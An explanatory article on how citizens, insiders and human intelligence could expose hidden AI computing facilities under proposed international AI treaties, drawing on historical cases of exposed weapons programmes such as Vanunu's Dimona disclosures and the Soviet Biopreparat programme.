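# Exposing hidden computing projects through citizens, insiders and intelligence from personnel

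## What is a hidden computing project, and how could people expose one?

A hidden computing project is a large computing facility, or a large use of computer chips, that its owner conceals from those entitled to know about it. The idea appears mostly in research on international agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). Several researchers have proposed that states cap the computing power anyone may use to build advanced AI systems, but few states would sign such a cap without a way to find out whether others were secretly breaking it. One way is to rely on people, such as a neighbour who becomes suspicious of a building, an engineer who reports an employer, or an official who talks to an inspector or a spy.

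### What there is to hide

A large computing facility is usually a data centre, a building or group of buildings full of servers. Servers for AI hold specialised chips, and researchers often measure a site's size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed.

The chips need a lot of power, cooling, networking and maintenance. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and about 150 megawatts with the rest of the servers and the network running. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which chillers or cooling towers have to remove. The chips also exchange data constantly, so hundreds of network switches are placed among the servers. Copper cable between racks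 works only up to about three metres and the usual optical cable up to about 50, so the equipment has to be close together. It also fails often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours. Many of the repairs are manual, such as unplugging a connector and plugging it back in, or wiping dust off a fibre.

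Software is the only part of such a project that isn't bulky. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that the leading openly available AI models are around one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary disk drive.

An owner can hide the building, the chips or the job the chips are running. The building can be underground or disguised as a factory. Teague and colleagues think either is likelier than a data centre on the seabed, which a rich state could build, but only at great cost and with long delays. The owner can get chips from smugglers and spread them across many small rooms instead of putting them in one large hall. Even if everybody knows about the building and the chips, the owner can still hide what the chips are being used for.

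Larger sites are much harder to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 has chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

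### Why anyone would look for one

The more developed of the two reasons in the literature is enforcing limits on AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they fear that building it with present methods would cause human extinction. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ total arithmetic operations, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeds at roughly 4 × 10²⁴. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

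All of those rules depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. A single hidden data centre, if large enough, would let its owner carry on while everyone else stopped, so Scher and colleagues treat assurance against secret projects as a key aim of the agreement. Suspicion alone could also do damage. Barnett points out that even a state that has honestly tracked all its own chips must find a way to let its rivals confirm it, which is awkward when military sites might house chips.

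People can want this ability without sharing the forecast of extinction. Barnett argues for keeping options open, because governments may later decide to halt, slow or steer AI development. In any of these cases, they would need to see how large numbers of chips are being used. But rules that rest on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety practices, could work with much less information.

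The other reason concerns digital minds, computer systems that have, or may have, experiences or interests that matter morally. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman observe that digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created", and that an owner could imprison, mistreat, copy or kill them without anything leaving the computer. They suggest services like those that protect children from abuse, and conclude that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of housing such minds, including privately owned computers. They offer all this tentatively and say they are not ready to endorse it.

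Digital minds that need protection may never exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, using a narrower definition of digital minds that requires a capacity for subjective experience. The median answers gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median estimates implied that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity to fare well or badly as a billion humans. These estimates should be discounted somewhat because, as Caviola and Saad warn, the survey drew on networks of people who already take the subject seriously.

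In the same survey, only 8 of 65 respondents thought a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be bad, when told to set aside problems of enforcement. One objection was that a ban might lead people to do the work in secret, with lower safety standards.

Informants need to know different things for the two purposes. A limit on AI development is measured in chips or operations, so a technician can report a room full of unregistered chips without knowing what they are doing. But nobody can see from the server hall whether a program has experiences. The survey's respondents were evenly split on whether developers would create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product of other work, and in the by-product case the staff might not realise they had anything to report.

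Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a few. If digital minds resemble such models, somebody could run a handful of them in a cupboard, and a search would be unlikely to find them. Running millions would take much more hardware, so looking for large facilities could help in that case.

### Checking known facilities and finding unknown ones

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. The verifier is the body or state that does the checking, and the inspected party is the state or company being checked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the inspected party the Prover, a term from computer security, because it is trying to prove that it has complied. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency acts as a third-party verifier, while the United States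 and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

In the process that Baker and colleagues describe, organisations first tell the verifier which large groups of chips they own and how they use them. A facility is declared if it appears in these reports and undeclared if its owner has left it out. The verifier then has to check that declared facilities are used as their owners say and that no undeclared ones exist.

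Checking a declared facility is technically difficult, but inspectors know where it is. They can count the chips, meter the electricity and rerun a sample of the work to see whether it gives the result the owner claimed. If these checks don't give enough confidence, a crude last resort is to shut the whole site down and watch that it stays off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as reliable.

Inspectors have nothing comparable for a building they don't know about. The verifier has to show that no such building exists anywhere in the territory of a state that may not want inspectors there. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the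 companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but they estimate that about a million chips would stay unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI had identified held 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

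They judge that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, even with a determined effort, though nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of that size, or of 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the parties managed to track every new chip from the factory onwards, hidden facilities could not restock, and the big search would be needed only once, when the agreement began.

Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible violator picks the route least likely to be detected, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Without a way to find undeclared data centres, even excellent monitoring of declared ones would mostly lead violators to build in secret.

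Investigators can also use satellite images, electricity data and checks on the chips themselves, but all three have trouble with undeclared sites. A device that monitors a chip's work is of little use unless it was built in beforehand or someone has already found the chip. Satellites may miss sites that draw less than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. In electricity data, a load of a hundred kilowatts looks like that of millions of ordinary commercial customers. An electrician who wired the racks knows where they are, even if satellites can't identify the building. Information from people is therefore most important for finding undeclared facilities, although it can also help with declared ones, for instance when an employee knows that the records shown to inspectors are false.

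All of this is still a matter of proposals. As of December 2026 no international agreement of this kind is in force.

### Three channels

In citizen reporting, people with no official role in verification report suspected violations. A resident might post photographs of a heavy new power line running to a warehouse that never seems to receive any goods. Baker and colleagues mention this channel only briefly, listing social media posts among the open sources that could reveal the construction of a hidden data centre. They class such sources as a supplement to stronger methods. That seems fair for reports from passers-by, who see only the outside of a building and can mistake a refrigerated warehouse for a data centre.

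An insider is anyone who learns of a project through their work, and a whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation. Insiders need not be employed by the project's owner. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds its data centre under water to hide it from satellites. The state may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build such things, and any employee of that company could report the job. Burying or disguising the site would avoid those specialists, but would probably still involve more accomplices than building in the open.

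The remaining channel is intelligence from personnel, which covers both interviews and espionage. Interviews take place with the inspected party's consent. They can work even on people who mean to keep the secret, because a group that has agreed on a false story may not tell it consistently. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, but an undeclared facility has no known staff to question. Aaron Scher, who helped draft the superintelligence agreement, therefore proposes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that inspectors interview researchers whom a secret project might want to hire and officials likely to know of one.

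Intelligence services can obtain secret information from people, known as human intelligence, without the target's consent. Scher suggests that they look for covert AI projects much as they have looked for covert weapons programmes. Hiring could also expose such a project, because few people can advance frontier AI research. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without somebody noticing.

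All three channels rely on the premise that a large secret project needs many people, and that a secret is hard to keep among many people. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage are three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. They are appealing largely because they need no new hardware and could start at short notice. Their reliability is much less clear, because a violator could confine the secret to a small group, vet its members carefully and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues accept that this might work.

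Automation is a more serious threat to the premise, because it lets a project grow without adding people who know about it. Scher expects that by the time any agreement came into force, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. He says these systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, but that monitoring them intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. Baker and colleagues expect that some humans would still be needed to lead the organisation and to build and maintain the data centre. Teague and colleagues note that a state could avoid some of the maintenance by installing a large stock of spare chips and connections and routing the work around whatever breaks, if it could accept the expense and the delay.

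## Where did the idea of reporting by citizens come from, and what are the objections?

The idea of asking the public to help check compliance with a treaty comes from nuclear disarmament. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed a version of it in 1946, and arms-control writers have revived it several times since. The only nuclear disarmament treaty so far leaves it out, so the evidence for and against it comes from proposals, opinion polls and comparisons with other kinds of informing.

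### "Inspection by the people"

In the late 1950s governments were arguing about a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1959 general disarmament reached the agenda of the United Nations (UN). Specialists who doubted that physical inspection would be enough began looking for other methods (Bansak, 2012). Two Americans, Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman, separately proposed that people report violations by their own governments and neighbours to an international authority.

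In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), Melman estimated that a state would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the world's larger territories, and that making them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work. Each missile had at least 20,000 parts. He argued that with so many people involved, even one defector could reveal the project. He also thought informants could make up for gaps in the other methods. Aerial photographs would not show well-concealed missiles that were already in place, and factory records were a poor guide to how many weapons a state had made in the past. But he noted that American workers often made parts without knowing what they were for, which would make it easier to keep a programme hidden.

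Others made legal proposals, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat later collected in *Societal Verification* (1993). Bohn wanted every government that signed an arms-control agreement to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the international agency, and to advertise that law to its citizens. Failing to advertise it would itself be a major violation. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revised UN Charter under which anyone who knew of a violation had to report it immediately. The UN would set rules for rewarding informants and giving them and their families asylum, and no country could penalise them, directly or indirectly.

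Szilard presented his version in a work of fiction, *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961). An informant receives a million dollars, tax-free, from the government he accuses, and has to return it if the information is wrong. He can walk into an office with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Szilard also argued the general case in *On Disarmament* (1961), a paper for the Pugwash conferences, where scientists met to discuss nuclear weapons. He wrote that inspection seemed almost impossible only because people imagined a foolproof treaty with every measure spelled out in advance.

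### From a treaty clause to a report

Rotblat, who had also worked on the atomic bomb and helped found Pugwash, revived the proposal in 1992 and named it societal verification. The Cold War had just ended, and abolishing nuclear weapons seemed to him a realistic aim. He thought instruments and inspectors could verify deep cuts in the arsenals. A treaty eliminating all nuclear weapons was harder to verify, because a state that kept even a few bombs could blackmail the rest. A verification system that worked 90 to 95% of the time was generally good enough for other weapons, but for nuclear weapons the error had to be close to zero.

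Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, lists what a system of citizen reporting needs. Enough people must be willing to report violations, and they need a safe way to do so. They must also learn of a violation and recognise it as one, and the authority receiving their reports must be able to tell true ones from false.

Rotblat wanted the treaty to include a clause making it both a right and a civic duty to report violations, which each party would then write into its own law. Telling an international body about a secret weapons plant would no longer be treason, because national law would require it. Portnoy doubted that a duty would achieve much. He expected most people to do nothing when their government's conduct contradicted its laws, especially if they thought events had justified the violation.

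Citizens would also need a way to send their reports. Bohn suggested telephone offices that could take anonymous calls despite wiretaps, and the sociologist Johan Galtung wanted a free radio transmitter in every household. Portnoy thought these ideas were more intrusive than governments would accept or the job required. He preferred Melman's idea of using the ordinary post, because inspectors can test it. They would keep mailing letters to their own published address from all over the country, and if any went missing or arrived opened, they would know that something was wrong. However, this tests only the postal service and can't reveal whether people are too frightened to write.

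A citizen who reports needs protection and perhaps a reward. Melman wanted the inspectorate to guarantee informants' safety automatically and help them move abroad. Portnoy could not see how anyone would deliver the money or secure the right to travel if a hostile government objected. Rotblat thought rewards might encourage false reports, and that people should generally report out of moral obligation, with no payment beyond their expenses.

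The public also has to know what to look for. Melman proposed that governments give the inspectorate radio and television time and newspaper space to explain why the agreement mattered and describe the signs of a violation, such as the use of certain machines or unusually precise parts. The signs of a data centre, such as large chillers and heavy power lines, are easy to list and recognise, but legal data centres have them too. An electrician may know that he is wiring a data centre but not that its owner never declared it. He could find out only if the verifier published a list of declared facilities, which governments might resist for military sites.

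Rotblat thought scientists could do more than the general public. He proposed watchdog organisations that would keep a register of people with relevant skills and notice when they changed jobs, stopped publishing or began recruiting more young researchers than their stated project needed. Scher's proposal to interview AI researchers is based on much the same reasoning.

Whether citizen reporting works depends on how many people a violation requires, and Portnoy and Rotblat disagreed about this for nuclear weapons. Rotblat thought nuclear weapons were especially suited to citizen reporting, because making them or maintaining a hidden arsenal takes many specialists and complex facilities. Portnoy agreed about large arsenals. If the superpowers froze their forces at more than a thousand missiles each, neither could build enough extra missiles to matter without thousands of citizens knowing.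 But under a total ban, he wrote, a small group of scientists and politicians might assemble three or four suitcase-sized warheads.

Hiding weapons that already exist is easier than making new ones in secret. Melman asked three teams of civilians to plan ways of cheating, and they found secret production very difficult. One team concluded that the best chance of cheating was to hide weapons while the agreement was coming into force, and Melman agreed. Similarly, a company or state that quietly keeps AI chips it has already bought needs far fewer accomplices than one that has to manufacture them in secret, although it still has to house and power them.

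### Would people report?

For Melman's book, the sociologist William Evan organised an opinion poll in six countries in March 1958. Interviewers asked whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons and missiles if a worldwide inspection organisation existed. They also asked respondents whether they themselves would report someone in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

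| Country | People interviewed | Favoured a duty to report | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 80% | 83% |

Evan was surprised to find more Americans willing to report than in favour of a duty for everyone to do so, having expected the opposite. Many of them explained that a citizen should obey the law. This is some evidence for making reporting a legal duty, despite Portnoy's doubts, though these respondents were probably not imagining a government that wanted them to break the law.

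Scientists and engineers were keener than everyone else, at 84% against 69%. Rotblat concluded that they were the key group, but the 84% is based on only 51 people across all six countries.

The wording makes the results hard to use. As Portnoy points out, nobody knows how many respondents took "someone" to include their own government. Those who pictured a criminal gang instead were agreeing to something much easier. Evan himself warned that people may not hold strong opinions about a proposal they have just heard of, so their answers might not predict their behavior.

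Melman replied that if even half of those who said yes acted on it, the support would still be massive. He is right that a few reports would be enough. But the government chooses who knows about a secret weapons plant, and it would try hard to choose people who would have said no, so those who know would not be a cross-section of the public.

### What became of the idea

Interest in reporting by citizens faded during the 1960s. Rotblat blames the worsening Cold War and the declining stature of the UN. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023), in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, add American fears of spying and the arrival of spy planes and satellites, which let states watch large nuclear sites without help from people nearby. Portnoy tried to revive the idea for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, because a satellite photograph can't show how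 many warheads a missile holds.

The next revival after Rotblat's came with social media. Between about 2012 and 2014, Rose Gottemoeller, a senior arms-control official at the US State Department, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, promoted the use of public data for verification. NTI's *Leveraging New Tools for Verification in the Facebook Era* lists satellite imagery, trade data, Facebook posts and tweets as possible sources. This idea was broader than Melman's. Gastelum, in *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, separates mobilising the public from observing data the public already produces. For example, someone whose holiday photograph happens to show a missile launcher hasn't reported anything, and may never learn that an analyst used the picture.

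Bryan Lee, who ran a programme at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, was sceptical. His article in WMD Junction, *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, describes successes that had raised hopes. Online volunteers searched satellite images for two climbers missing in the Andes and directed rescuers to within about 300 metres of the bodies. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people sent in more than 2,500 reports by text message. Exposing a hidden project is harder, because nobody was trying to conceal the climbers and people in Haiti did not risk prison for sending a text. Lee warns that social media posts are not anonymous and that states control the gateways to the internet. He expected the new tools to help experts much more than amateurs.

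Al-Sayed and colleagues describe a growing community of independent analysts who study commercial satellite images and other public material. Most of them work in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to examine countries that their own governments already distrust. Rotblat had wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account. Al-Sayed and colleagues warn that without that purpose, the practice may spread distrust and even be destabilising. *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (Al-Sayed, 2022) had already questioned the impression that more transparency would almost certainly bring security. The same could easily happen with computing. If American volunteers searched only for Chinese data centres, China would have good reason to regard them as an extension of American intelligence.

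Rotblat's own version came up again in 2017, when states were negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) urged them to include a "Rotblat clause", which would require each party to pass laws obliging its citizens to report prohibited activities and protecting those who did. The paper cited Mordechai Vanunu, the technician whom Israel jailed for 18 years for revealing its nuclear weapons programme, as an example of what can happen to people without such protection. The negotiators did not agree to the clause.

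### Disloyalty

Most people dislike informers. Rotblat acknowledged this, observing that children won't tell on their siblings and that trade unionists ostracise colleagues who expose unfair practices. Nations ask for the same loyalty and enforce it with prison. He answered that reporting would carry less stigma if the law required it. He also hoped that people would develop a loyalty to mankind on top of their loyalty to their country, because nuclear war threatened everyone.

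Evan's poll gives this some support. In all six countries, the more people worried about a nuclear war, the more willing they were to report. The argument is weaker for AI, at least for now, because people who don't believe that advanced AI endangers humanity lack that reason to put humanity before their country.

Portnoy's reply relies on a less demanding motive, patriotism. States sign an agreement because each expects to benefit from it, so a citizen who reports a violation is protecting the national interest. The poll fits this too. Evan also questioned 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that stresses patriotism and military strength, and 59% said they would report a violation. But the argument fails once people come to believe that the other side is cheating, because they then see a secret project as self-defence and keeping quiet about it as patriotic.

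Loyalty to the nation is much less of an obstacle to reporting when a company hides a data centre from its own government, because an employee who reports it may be betraying colleagues but isn't betraying the country.

### A society of informers

Even if reporting is right in each case, a country where everyone might be an informer could be a miserable place to live. The best measurement of the damage comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.84% of the population. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied what later happened to people who had lived among these informers.

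The researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of East Germany's district borders. Such counties could have similar histories but very different numbers of informers, because the country was run almost entirely from Berlin while the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory. Simply comparing places with many and few informers could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already discontented or the economy was different. To keep purely local reasons for recruiting from distorting the result, the researchers also predicted the number of informers in each county from the average in the rest of its district. They then used a long-running household survey to follow people according to where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if those people had since moved.

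The Stasi's main type of informer made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, about 0.14 percentage points, lowered people's trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, as measured in 2003 and 2008. It also cut monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, or about five days a year. The effect on trust is fairly small, but it was still present almost two decades after the Stasi had gone. *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, from the researchers' institute, ZEW, adds that the effects weaken with each generation and that the Stasi alone can't explain the gap between East and West.

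Citizen reporting as Melman or Rotblat imagined it would work very differently from the Stasi's informer system. Stasi officers picked their informers and generally turned volunteers away. The informers met an officer regularly and reported what they had learned from friends, neighbours and colleagues. A treaty inspectorate would wait for volunteers and want to hear about only one narrow subject. The study is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much harm citizen reporting would do. It does show that secret, continuous reporting on private life does lasting harm, and some versions of citizen reporting would resemble that more than others.

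Whether citizen reporting would lead people to spy on each other depends largely on the size of what the law forbids. People can notice a site with 100,000 chips without spying on friends. But a limit as low as the 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, or a law protecting digital minds on privately owned computers, would give people reasons to report on computers in their neighbours' homes. Bohn's plan to punish people who stay silent would make matters worse, because everyone who knew of a violation would have to fear that the others who knew would report them.

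### False reports

An inspectorate that invites letters from the public will get many that are mistaken and some that are malicious. A government planning to cheat could even send false reports itself, to exhaust the inspectors or discredit the system. Rotblat would ignore anonymous reports, check each informant's good faith before acting and perhaps punish deliberate lies. These measures would reduce the number of reports to investigate, but they would also silence people who are afraid to give their names. Bohn wanted anonymous telephone offices for those people.

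Portnoy proposed filtering the reports instead. The authority would pass reports about one country to a rival power, which would compare them with information from its spies and its national technical means (a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites). Most reports would go no further. If one still looked serious, the accused government would have to explain itself, with documents and, if necessary, an inspection, and would face sanctions if it failed or refused to do so.

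His model was the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 complaints since 1953. It rejected about 95% of them without asking the government concerned to comment, and only about 18 cases went on to a higher body. This record shows that a small institution can sort through thousands of complaints from strangers. It is weaker evidence that one could withstand sabotage, because the people complaining to the Commission were mostly trying to win a case, not to overwhelm it with complaints. Today, a saboteur could use a language model to write thousands of plausible reports in an afternoon.

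The filter also works best for large sites, where it is needed least. A rival can quickly check a report of a 100-megawatt site against satellite images. If a report concerns a few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse, there may be nothing to compare it with, and the rival can settle the matter only by visiting the site. Portnoy saw that a rival might insist on such visits while the accused state regarded them as spying, so each report could start a new quarrel. He recommended that citizen reporting begin as a supplement to other methods and be given more weight only as the parties learned to trust it.

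### Closed states

The most common objection is that citizens will report in democracies but keep quiet in dictatorships. Melman largely conceded this, writing that inspection in the Soviet Union would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors unless the Soviet system changed. He hoped, though, that their presence might gradually encourage people to come forward.

Others were more optimistic. Portnoy cites writers who thought an autocracy might produce more informants than a democracy because more people resent it. He adds that any attempt to suppress reports would itself be evidence of a violation. In 1960, when a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors, Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. He risked nothing by saying so, but Portnoy reasonably argued that the only way to find out whether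 he meant it was to propose it.

Rotblat considered what Iraq under Saddam Hussein could do if nearly every other state had signed the treaty. It could refuse to join, but the others would take this as a sign that it wanted the bomb and impose sanctions. Or it could join and accept monitoring offices on its territory, where citizens could report. This only works if nearly all other states sign the treaty and are prepared to enforce it. Even then, an Iraqi engineer would have to enter one of those offices and risk being seen by anyone watching it.

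A closed state can also use compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of a secret that their task requires. Portnoy quotes an American negotiator who said that even high officials in the Soviet Union knew only part of the picture.

Worse, a government can use citizen reporting to catch people who inform the inspectors. Portnoy was encouraged by the Soviet Union's strong tradition of ordinary people helping to enforce the law, but the same people could just as well report a colleague seen posting a letter to the inspectors. The Stasi had informers in workplaces, and according to DW's *Citizen Spies* their main motive was political conviction. A state could also offer a reward for denouncing spies, and define a spy as anyone who talks to foreigners about a secret site.

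The state has most of the advantages in that contest. Someone who denounces a colleague to the police can collect the reward and stay in the country, while someone who writes to an international inspectorate may have to get their family out before they can safely be paid. If ten people know about a hidden data centre and one is thinking of reporting it, any of the other nine could inform the government.

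This would make citizen reporting awkward to negotiate between the United States and China. Portnoy faced the same imbalance in 1971 when he applied his scheme to the superpowers. He relied mainly on American openness to show that the United States was complying, and on a missile-test ban, which other states could monitor from outside, to restrain the Soviet Union. A hidden data centre has no obvious equivalent of a missile test. American negotiators could reasonably object that a duty to report would expose their own country's secrets far more reliably than China's.

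## What have insiders revealed about secret weapons programmes?

Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes in democracies and dictatorships, but usually only after years of work, and several went to prison or died for it. Other programmes stayed secret for over a decade while employing tens of thousands of people. Governments have also sometimes believed insiders who were lying.

### Germany and Israel

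After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and barred it from having an air force. The army evaded the limits from early on, partly through secret cooperation with Soviet Russia that began in 1921. In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly edited by the pacifist Carl von Ossietzky, published an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist. The article's last page and a half described how the army was secretly building up an air force, with help from the airline Lufthansa and a hidden department at a Berlin airfield.

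There is no good count of the people who knew, but there must have been many, because the army had told the civilian government about its secret programmes in 1926. Parts of the story were also already public, because the bankruptcy of a film company in 1927 had exposed a secret fund that the navy used for rearmament.

At a closed trial in November 1931, prosecution witnesses testified that the information in Kreiser's article was true and should have stayed secret. The defence wanted to prove that foreign governments had known it for years, but the court refused to hear any of its 19 witnesses. The court sentenced both men to 18 months, reasoning that a citizen owes loyalty to his country and may not denounce treaty violations on his own initiative. Rotblat later wanted to reverse this rule.

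Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before an amnesty, but the Nazis arrested him again in February 1933, hours after the Reichstag fire. He won the Nobel Peace Prize after this second arrest. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Carl von Ossietzky*, guards severely maltreated him in the Sonnenburg concentration camp, and he died in 1938 as a result of his imprisonment. His magazine's disclosure did nothing to stop rearmament. The Allied inspectors who had monitored German disarmament had left in 1927, so Kreiser had no inspectorate to write to.

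Israel's nuclear programme had a much more clearly defined group of insiders. The Dimona complex in the Negev desert employed about 2,700 people, a figure that Nuclear Weapon Archive appears to take from Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who exposed it. Only 150 of them worked in the underground plant that separated plutonium, according to a passage from Seymour Hersh's book *The Samson Option* on the blog Exploring Real History (2018). Vanunu was one of the 150. The plant had been producing warheads for 20 years by the time the Sunday Times published his account, *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), in October 1986.

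Dimona's security staff questioned Vanunu repeatedly in 1984 and noted his left-wing and pro-Arab views in his file, but he kept his access. He lost his job in a round of layoffs in 1985, but his union won it back. He then smuggled in a camera, took 57 photographs and resigned a few months later with severance pay and a good reference. His case shows that even careful vetting can fail to prevent leaks.

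The Sunday Times feared a hoax because the forged Hitler Diaries had recently embarrassed it. It sent a reporter to Israel to check who Vanunu was, and had two experts question Vanunu, the former American weapons designer Theodore Taylor and the British physicist Frank Barnaby. Vanunu said the plant made about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year and that each weapon used about 4. That works out to seven or eight weapons a year, or roughly 150 over 20 years. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) gives the experts' estimate as 100 to 200 weapons.

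Vanunu supplied proof that Israel had nuclear weapons and a much better estimate of the size of its arsenal. Close observers already knew that Israel had the bomb, and MERIP notes that 62% of Israelis were convinced of it in a poll ten years earlier. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* points out that his revelations were not entirely new but, unlike earlier reports, came from an identifiable source. He was not reporting a violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, because Israel had never joined it.

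Before the story appeared, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Italy, where others drugged him and took him to Israel. He spent more than 11 of his 18 years in prison in solitary confinement, and as of 2026 the government still won't let him leave the country. The freelance journalist who offered Vanunu's story to newspapers reportedly also offered to help the Israeli consulate find him.

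### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union hid a far larger programme for about 15 years. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed germ weapons under cover of vaccine and drug research. At its height the whole programme, including military laboratories, employed around 60,000 people.

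In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany reported a military accident within months, and the American government demanded an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some well-qualified Western scientists found this plausible, and the cause stayed in dispute until 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that it was military. Thousands of residents had some idea of what had happened, but the rumours that reached the West weren't good enough to settle the question.

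Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first insider to confirm that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. He defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989 and told British intelligence that the programme was about ten times larger than Western governments had thought. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites to check. Their hosts had removed or hidden equipment and evaded questions, but the visitors still saw test chambers and production capacity that made little sense for civilian work.

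Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was one of the officials in charge of deceiving them. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to former American weapons sites. He said he had always believed that the United States had a secret programme too, but that he found no evidence of one there. He moved to the United States in 1992 and gave the CIA a much fuller description of the Soviet programme than Pasechnik could. Specialists have since doubted some of what he said about particular weapons, such as a combined smallpox and Ebola virus, but nobody seriously disputes his overall account.

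Neither man went to prison, because both were in the West before they talked. Most of their colleagues could not travel, and many knew only the cover story or their own piece of the work. According to Alibek, staff also stayed silent because they believed the other side was cheating, which defeats Portnoy's argument about patriotism. This is one man's flattering explanation of his own conduct, but it suggests that letting a rival's staff see that you are complying may do more to bring them forward than appealing to their conscience.

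### Known to a rival, hidden from the public

Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information to themselves and raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, because they didn't want to wreck their relations with him by accusing him in public. The public therefore didn't learn of the programme for more than two years after the two governments did.

The clearest example of this difference is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts its peak workforce at nearly 129,000 and says the FBI checked every worker. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, staff lived on site and could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. Security officers still investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and leaked information. Even so, the public did not learn what the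 project was for until August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and announced the project.

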